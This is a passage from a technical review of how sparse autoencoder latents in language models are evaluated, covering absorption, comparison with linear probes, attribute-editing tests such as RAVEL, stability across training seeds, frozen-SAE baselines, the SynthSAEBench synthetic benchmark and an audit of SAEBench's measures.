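Sensitivity correlated only weakly with how well an automatic explanation predicted a latent's firings (0.24), and hardly at all with how often the latent fired or how closely its direction matched another latent's. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption would produce this decline, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

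Ten passages give only a rough score for one latent. A latent that fires on 80% of suitable text would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. The test is also better at finding latents that are unreliable in general than latents that fail on one word. If a latent for cities fails only on Detroit, the test might miss it because the language model could write all ten passages about other cities.

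### Comparing with a probe

A linear probe can show whether the model represents a case that the latent missed. In the example, the researcher would train the probe on cities other than Detroit, because a probe trained on Detroit might only have learned to recognise the word. If the probe then classifies "Detroit" as a US city, the activation contains information that Detroit shares with the other cities.

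A probe can also learn concepts that merely accompany the right one, so it isn't ground truth. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, then made pairs of these properties increasingly correlated in the training data, for instance by giving more of the science sentences positive sentiment. Probes identified the concepts better than SAE latents did until the correlation reached about 0.9, but they became less accurate once it exceeded 0.5. Similarly, a US cities probe trained on sports reports could learn to detect team names.

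Even a probe that detects a concept perfectly may not point in the concept's direction. Suppose the model writes "US city" along $u$ and "sports team" along $v$, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of $c$. An activation with strengths $a$ and $b$ is then

$$x = a\,u + b\,v$$

Projecting it onto $u$ gives $a + bc$, which includes some of the sports concept. A probe can remove that part by using the weights $w = u - c\,v$:

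$$w\cdot x = a(1-c^2)$$

This depends only on the city concept, but $w$ points in a different direction from $u$. If $c$ is 0.5, their cosine similarity is 0.87. A faithful latent's encoder may therefore resemble the probe more than its decoder does. The decoder is better compared with the difference between the average activation on text with the concept and the average on closely matched text without it. That difference is also distorted if the two sets of text differ in other ways.

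### Sorting the misses

Suppose 150 of the example's 190 misses are on "Detroit", which appears exactly 150 times, and the other 40 are scattered across other cities. The latent's overall recall is 0.81, but its recall is zero on Detroit and 810/850 = 0.95 on the other cities combined. If misses were equally likely on every word, only about 28 would have been on Detroit.

This pattern suggests absorption but doesn't prove it. The latent might have split, or "Detroit" might mostly refer to a sports team in this text, in which case the labels are wrong. Three further checks can distinguish these explanations:

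- Does the probe trained without Detroit classify these tokens as US cities?
- Does another latent fire on them and write along the "US city" direction, as latent 1085 did for "short" when latent 6510 was silent?
- Does removing that part of the other latent's contribution make the model worse at using the fact that Detroit is a US city?

If the answer to all three is yes, absorption is the best explanation. If the other latent covers a whole group, such as all Midwestern cities, splitting is more likely.

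If the 190 misses are spread over many cities, roughly in proportion to how often each appears, that suggests noise or a poor threshold. To tell which, the researcher can look at the encoder's scores before the ReLU or threshold sets them to zero. If most of the missed tokens score just below the threshold, lowering it would recover them but also cause more false alarms. If they score no higher than ordinary words, the threshold isn't the problem.

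Misses can also have something in common other than the word. If they all come from tables or Spanish text, the latent may represent a narrower concept than its label suggests. If the probe misses the same tokens, the model may not represent them as US cities.

The researcher should also compare the latent's average activation on each city. If it is 3 on most cities and 1 on Detroit, partial absorption is possible.

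### Comparing the encoder with the decoder

The encoder and decoder can have different faults, so the researcher should compare each with the directions for the intended concept and for likely contaminants. In the simple models, absorption subtracts some of the "Detroit" direction from only the encoder of the US cities latent, while hedging adds some of it to both the encoder and the decoder.

The cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder is easier to calculate but less informative. It is 0.71 in the toy model of full absorption, but a faithful encoder may also have a lower similarity because it needs to tilt away from overlapping concepts, as derived earlier. A distorted latent can still have a high similarity, since hedging can tilt the encoder and decoder in the same way.

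This step can only find contaminants that someone thinks to check for. The hedging degree covers a wider range, but measuring it requires training the SAE further, and it is an average over all latents.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Ablating the latent on "Chicago" should impair the model's answer about the state or country more than removing a random direction of the same size does. A small effect is ambiguous because other latents may supply the same information. Steering should start near the latent's normal activation range.

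A latent that fires selectively can still have broad effects. In the sentences Mueller and colleagues tested, most latents predicted only one of the four concepts, but steering the best latent for one concept often changed several others. Side effects therefore have to be tested separately from when a latent fires.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RAVEL, a benchmark for this kind of side effect. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. To test whether part of an activation represents the continent, a researcher gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with its value for Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement should leave French as the answer to "People in Paris speak".

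The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes correctly. The Isolation score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, using either entities or prompt wordings that the methods had not seen:

| What the researchers replaced | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
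| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a probe-based method | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Directions trained to change one attribute and preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The Cause and Isolation scores are more informative separately than averaged into the overall score. If the model answers every prompt correctly, an intervention that does nothing has an Isolation score of 100% and a Cause score of about zero, for an average of about 50%. The table also shows that the directions that predicted an attribute were not the best ones for changing it, which is another reason not to treat probes as the standard.

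Some latents that fail by changing two attributes at once might accurately reflect how the model stores them. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested a city's country and continent, two attributes that the model does separate. For 40 cities, they tried to change the country without changing the continent, and the reverse. Directions trained for the task scored about 95%, and individual neurons about 70%. The best of four public SAEs matched the neurons, and the other three did worse. At layer 1, the best SAE's latents changed the country correctly 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51%.

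Reconstruction error explains part of the poor results. With one of the SAEs, the model got only about half of the facts right after the researchers replaced its activation with an unedited reconstruction. Adding the reconstruction error back, as the first-letter absorption experiments did, would keep this loss from affecting the test.

More recent SAEs have scored higher on related tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 (0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation) for one group of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The model and test set-up differ from those of 2024, so the scores aren't directly comparable. On a separate benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (*MIB*, 2025) again found that a supervised method was best at locating the concepts a model uses and that SAE latents were no better than neurons.

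These tests mostly evaluate groups of latents. In the version that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, training selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. That suits an attribute such as country, which has many values. A single "France" latent could be faithful and still fail the Cause test, because turning it off wouldn't make the model place Paris in Japan. For one latent, it makes more sense to test whether turning it off makes France less likely and leaves unrelated attributes unchanged.

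### Changing the wording and the source

A latent can miss its concept in some kinds of text, as the "living room" latent missed the French phrase, so the researcher should test more than one kind. A faithful latent should keep firing when the wording changes but the concept remains, for example when the researcher translates the text, adds typing errors, or moves a city from a sentence to a table. It should stop firing when the same word no longer refers to the concept, as in "a phoenix rose from the ashes" for a latent that represents the city of Phoenix.

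The probe should be tested with the same changes. If it still detects US cities in Spanish text but the latent doesn't, the SAE has probably failed to capture something the model represents. If both fail, the model may lack a concept that spans the two languages, or the probe may have learned only English cues. Training a new probe on some of the Spanish text would help distinguish these explanations.

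### Looking for the latent in other SAEs

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a latent represents something the model uses, one might expect it to appear with any seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched each latent with a unique partner in the other SAE to maximize total similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% between two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

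Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted its firings well, but its closest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable latent can therefore be missing from an SAE trained with a different seed.

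The share depends heavily on the SAE:

- **Width:** *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.
- **Design:** Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs.
- **Training data:** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of close matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction and several benchmark scores had changed little.

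Good benchmark scores therefore don't imply that individual latents are reproducible. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured each latent's stability by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counting how often its decoder direction reappeared with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the SAEs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and more often tracked word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did.

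Together, these unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. The weekday circle may be an example, since several sets of latents could cover it equally well. If a latent doesn't reappear in another SAE, the researcher should check whether a group of latents there can reconstruct its contribution.

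Comparing SAEs of different widths can help test for absorption. If a narrower SAE has a cities latent that fires on Detroit, and a wider one has a separate Detroit latent and a cities latent that doesn't fire on it, that is evidence of absorption. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 59.2% of the latents at width 512 had a match in every larger SAE tested. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

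### When two latents count as the same

All of these percentages depend on how researchers decide that two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions the latents write. Activation similarity compares when and how strongly they fire, averaging over the same text:

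$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' activations is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. Causal similarity is the cosine similarity between the changes in the model's output from ablating each latent.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the latents reconstruct every activation perfectly:

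1. Suppose all activations lie along one direction $g$, with varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2, and another fires when it is above 2. Both write $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1. They never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0.
2. Suppose every activation is $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Both latents fire with strength $z$, but one writes $g_1$ and the other writes $g_2$. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

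Causal similarity depends on both the firing pattern and what later layers do with the directions. If those layers act like a fixed matrix $J$, it equals

$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

Two latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have a high causal similarity. Even latents that do fire together and write in nearly the same direction can have opposite effects. Suppose one writes $u + 0.1v$ and the other writes $u - 0.1v$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and of equal length. Their decoder similarity is 0.98. If later layers ignore $u$ and use only $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

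*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often matched latents have the same effect in two models that process images. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7. That threshold is close to Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared latent, so two latents that count as shared may not have the same effect.

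As a check, Li also shuffled the encoders among the latents in copies of the SAEs. Every decoder direction still had a perfect match, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Testing the output takes more computation than comparing what the latents write at their own layer. If $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ the activation similarity, and $r$ the ratio of the second latent's overall activation size to the first's, the relative squared difference at that layer is

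$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Li found that applying the same limit of 0.25 to this number correctly predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs. The limit is fairly strict, since two equally active latents whose decoder and activation similarities are both 0.9 have a difference of 0.38 and fail.

Agreement between seeds still doesn't show that a latent is faithful, because the training loss can favor the same distortion in every run. Two latents can also measure as similar even when one misses an important part of the concept. Suppose one SAE's cities latent fires equally on all 1,000 city tokens, and another SAE's is identical except that it doesn't fire on the 150 that mention Detroit. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.85}$, or about 0.92. The difference at the layer is 0.15, which is well within Li's limit.

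## Testing dictionaries and benchmarks against known answers, 2025 to 2026

Testing one latent takes many steps, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually compare SAEs by average scores. These scores are useful only if bad SAEs score low. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked this with SAEs that should score low, such as ones trained on models that had learned nothing, and with synthetic data whose true features they knew. Some SAEs scored well without having found the right concepts.

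### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model
- the model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input)
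- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from each SAE. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent fired. Latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained model, and both scored much better than the control.

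A random network can produce easily explained latents because each token still has the same embedding every time it appears. The network's activations therefore contain a consistent signal for each token, which a latent can detect. In an untrained model, one latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Simple explanations predict well when such latents fire, although the model has learned nothing about sport or documents.

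Random layers can also preserve superposition. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same few active concepts, in new directions. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues didn't determine which effect matters more in language models.

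They did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $v$ in its top examples, the entropy of the latent is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

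The first version of the study suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The latest version concludes only that high average interpretability scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. The entropy results support this narrower conclusion, since the SAEs found something in the trained models that the average scores did not reflect.

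### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

Reconstruction scores don't depend on a language model's judgement, but they can be misleading too. Researchers usually report explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

The fraction compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

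Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs with high explained variance had found the right directions. They gave 3,200 true features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active on each input. Each SAE had the ideal width and L0 for this data.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). In a more realistic test, the most common features were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest. All the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in that test, but these three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common.

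A rough calculation shows how the wrong directions can explain so much. Suppose an SAE has 3,200 completely random directions and uses the 20 that best match each activation. In 100 dimensions, these 20 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28 with the activation. When the SAE adds them together, the parts along the activation reinforce one another, for a total length of $20 \times 0.28 = 5.6$. The remaining parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, leaving a length of about $\sqrt{20 \times 0.92} \approx 4.3$. With the right overall scale, the sum explains this share of the variance:

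$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2+4.3^2} \approx 0.63$$

So an SAE could get most of the way to 67% just by having many directions to choose from.

TopK SAEs were the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when frequencies varied, so the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents per input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

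### Freezing part of an SAE

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three kinds that could learn only in part:

- In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

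If a score measures whether an SAE has learned the model's concepts, normal SAEs should do much better than these. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The last column is the overall score on RAVEL, the attribute-editing benchmark.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents | RAVEL |
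|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explanations of the Soft-Frozen latents were also nearly as accurate as explanations of normal ones (0.88 compared with 0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match normal SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every measure, and their headline comparison uses different baselines for different measures. Across two models, normal SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21, and better RAVEL scores in 20. Still, some gaps are surprisingly small. An SAE with random decoder directions scores only 0.03 lower than a normal SAE on single-latent probing.

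One reason is the size of the dictionary. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a label by chance.

The baselines are also partly trained. The Frozen Decoder SAE has a fully trained encoder, which is the only part that probing uses. A Soft-Frozen direction can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept. For comparison, the latent that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe.

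Tightening the limit on decoder movement from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores therefore depend little on how far the decoder directions can move, though the tighter limit still allows some learning.

The RAVEL comparison is less informative at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and the frozen versions scored 0.48 to 0.52. An intervention that changes nothing can score about 0.5. Since the normal SAEs barely beat that, the similar scores don't show that the frozen ones had learned anything comparable.

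Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't conclude that SAEs themselves have failed.

### A larger set of true features

Frozen baselines can show that a score overstates an SAE's quality, but they can't show which SAE has the best latents. *SynthSAEBench* provides synthetic data for comparing SAEs, with 16,384 true features in a 768-dimensional space. The data imitates three properties that cause trouble for SAEs in language models.

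The first is superposition. With 21 times as many features as dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees to create hierarchy. Each parent has four children, and each tree extends three levels below its root. At most one child of a parent can fire at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.

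Correlation comes from the way the benchmark decides which features fire. For each input, it draws a number $g_i$ from a bell curve for every feature, and the feature fires if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's intended frequency and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a cut-off on the bell curve. If the numbers were independent, so would the features be. But each number depends partly on 25 random factors that all the features share, so features that respond to these factors in similar ways tend to fire together. The rules for parents and children then remove any combinations that the hierarchy forbids.

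On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to imitate the shortage of latents in language-model SAEs.

The benchmark uses two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. F1 measures how well each latent's firing matches that of its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the best peak scores on both, but their F1 reached only about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information about the features that the latents did not capture.

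Matching Pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed the data best, had poor MCC and F1 scores. They choose latents one at a time, taking the direction that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating on what remains.

To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. The greater overlap lowered explained variance for the other SAEs but raised it for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time and apparently uses accidental overlaps between directions. Each latent it selects can correct the errors left by earlier ones, even if none of them corresponds to an active feature.

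*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test, meaning that passing it is a minimum requirement. Every true feature in the benchmark is a direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may not hold.

This argument works only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways. By the benchmark's own estimate, its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the model has far fewer concepts, an SAE could fail the benchmark because of overlap that wouldn't occur in practice.

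### Which benchmark scores to trust

In May 2026, Chanin used this data to test SAEBench itself. The audit covered six measures of general quality:

| Measure | What it tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can predict a label, on 5 datasets | Usable |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets and with more careful probe training | Most reliable |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a written explanation predicts when a latent fires | Usable, but separates SAEs poorly |
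| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one attribute and leaves others alone | Overall score usable, but its two parts are too noisy separately |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class damages only that class's probe | Fails |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating the latents for a misleading cue stops a probe from relying on it | Fails |

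Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, five types at seven L0 values each, and used rank correlation to compare their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Sparse probing with 16 latents correlated with MCC at 0.49 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features common enough for the SAEs to represent. TPP's correlation with MCC was about zero at its standard setting of 10 ablated latents. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score worse at the higher setting.

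The audit also included a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths. Even at SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE.

A dictionary with many inaccurate directions can still score almost perfectly on sparse probing. When each task was to detect a single feature, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy with 16 latents, although their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

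Automatic interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check either against the true features. The other checks used SAEs trained on language models. In one, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score in single runs for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.035 for sparse probing with one. The gap of 0.03 between normal and Frozen Decoder SAEs is below the 0.035 threshold. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the remaining noise could still hide a real difference.

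Another test tracked the scores of four SAEs during training. With 500 latents ablated, TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued, as if the SAEs were getting worse. For two of the four SAEs, SCR scores also fell at the standard setting.

The last comparison used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one training setting, with three seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. This is a practical problem because researchers often propose changes of about this size.

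Chanin also created damaged versions of SAEs. One has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so that each latent fires at the right times but writes another latent's direction. Another has random weights and a threshold that gives it about the same L0 as the original. For a Gemma Scope SAE, the scores were:

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automatic interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
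| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The probing measures and automatic interpretability use only the encoder's output, so shuffling the decoder did not change their scores. They would also miss a latent that fires correctly but has a decoder direction that mixes concepts, as a hedged latent can. RAVEL, TPP and SCR all clearly detected the shuffling. TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero, but other problems make these two benchmarks poor guides to overall quality.

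### Why the rankings disagree

Matryoshka SAEs did best in *SynthSAEBench*, but on Korznikov and colleagues' data they did about as badly as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs did best on that data, but *SynthSAEBench* didn't test plain TopK SAEs, so the two studies directly conflict only about Matryoshka SAEs.

This is partly because the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are independent and have no hierarchy. Matryoshka training therefore has no parent features to find, but its small inner dictionaries still encourage feature mixing.

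The data can't be the only reason, though, because Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four SAE types on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Matryoshka again came last on their measure of recovery, the average cosine similarity between true features and their best matches:

| SAE type | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
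| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

An L0 of 100 is about three times the number of features active in the data, and *SynthSAEBench* tested nothing above 45. But an L0 of 20 is within its range, so L0 doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. Training details may matter more. At low L0, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired, and *SynthSAEBench* changed the loss to revive them, which improved the scores. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own smaller experiment.

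The scoring also differs in how it treats duplicate latents. Suppose two latents match feature A exactly and neither matches feature B. If each latent is scored by its own best match, both get 1. MCC pairs one latent with A and the other with B, so the duplicate lowers the score.

The averages in the table also can't come from scoring 4,096 latents against all 16,384 features. Each latent would have to cover four features, and a latent divided equally among four perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.5 with each. Korznikov and colleagues must therefore have used wider SAEs or averaged over something other than the full set of features, and either would make their scores not comparable with MCC. To settle the ranking, someone would need to apply both scores to both sets of SAEs.

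The choice of score affects which L0 looks best, even within one study. A higher L0 makes latents fire more often when their feature is absent, which lowers F1. MCC depends only on the decoder directions, and in Chanin's audit it stayed level or rose slightly as L0 increased.

TopK's advantage on synthetic data also didn't carry over to a language model. On Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the frozen and normal versions was about the same for TopK as for other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on the synthetic data was probably an artefact of how they had simplified it.

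### From synthetic data to language models

*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns that researchers had seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstructions, and linear probes outperform SAE latents. This is some evidence that the data is realistic, although other kinds of data might produce the same patterns.

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, and changing such properties in a test can change its results. When Chanin varied how often the features fired and how much their strengths differed, the correlation between SCR at its standard setting and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each of the new tests used only five trained SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely, ahead of the newer designs.

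A perfect score would show that an SAE can find directions someone put into the data, but not how it handles a concept with no single direction, such as the weekday circle, or whether a language model uses the directions the SAE finds in it.

*SynthSAEBench* also uses the SAEs' failures to argue that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the assumption that concepts are directions. The experiments show that current SAEs fail even when the assumption is true. But the assumption could also be false in a language model, and synthetic data that has it built in can't rule that out.

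## Whether there is an undistorted concept to recover

Calling a latent distorted implies that it should have represented something else. In synthetic data, that something is a true feature. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, and researchers disagree about whether there could be one. They hold four main views, some of which are compatible:

- A model has definite concept directions, and better training could recover them.
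- Splitting, absorption and similar oddities follow from the SAE's training objective, so they reveal little about the model.
- There are many ways to divide up a model's activations, and none of them is the correct one.
- A latent should be judged by what people can do with it, whether or not it matches a true concept.

### Directions that better training could find

Chanin and others who test SAEs on synthetic data assume that a model has definite concept directions. Some of the best evidence that this holds for real models comes from the word "short", because the model uses its first letter even though the "starts with S" latent misses it. Some repairs also work, such as choosing the right L0 on synthetic data or using Matryoshka training to reduce absorption.

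But first letters are an easy case, because the concept has a precise definition and the researchers chose it in advance. Finding a definite direction for one concept doesn't show that the whole activation is made of such directions. A concept such as harmful intent might have no direction of its own.

It would be evidence against this view if an SAE design recovered nearly all the true features from realistic synthetic data, including correlated and hierarchical ones, but still learned a different dictionary each time it was trained on a language model's activations. No design has come close enough on synthetic data to allow that test. Until one does, the view is hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the training method.

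### What the objective does to "dog" and "labrador"

Dorrell (2026) asks in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* what an SAE would learn if training worked perfectly. The theory uses the L1 loss but leaves out the encoder, so each latent can take any non-negative activation.

Suppose one latent represents "dog", another represents "labrador", and the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does. Their directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$. As in the earlier absorption proof, the SAE can move a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the dog direction into the labrador latent without changing the reconstruction. For each unit of labrador activation, the dog latent's activation falls by $\varepsilon$, while the labrador direction gets longer by only about $\varepsilon c$. If the penalty includes the direction's length, it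 changes by

$$-\varepsilon\,(1-c)$$

This is negative unless $c = 1$, when the two directions are identical. The SAE can therefore always lower its loss by starting to absorb, so a dictionary containing this pair isn't even a local minimum. (Dorrell shows that fixing every direction's length at 1 leads to equivalent solutions.)

The change is possible because the dog latent is always on when the labrador latent is, so its activation has room to fall. Suppose the labrador latent also fires on Labrador, the region of Canada, when the dog latent is off. The dog latent's activation would then have to become negative. The SAE could avoid this only by raising the dog latent's activation on every input and subtracting the excess with the decoder bias, which would increase the penalty. The pair can be stable if

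$$1-c \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest labrador activation while the dog latent is off}}{\text{average labrador activation over all inputs}}$$

A similar lower limit applies to latents that are never off together. Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents jointly and requires that when any one is off, the others still vary over a wide enough range. Independent sparse concepts easily meet this condition, and so do mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of the categories.

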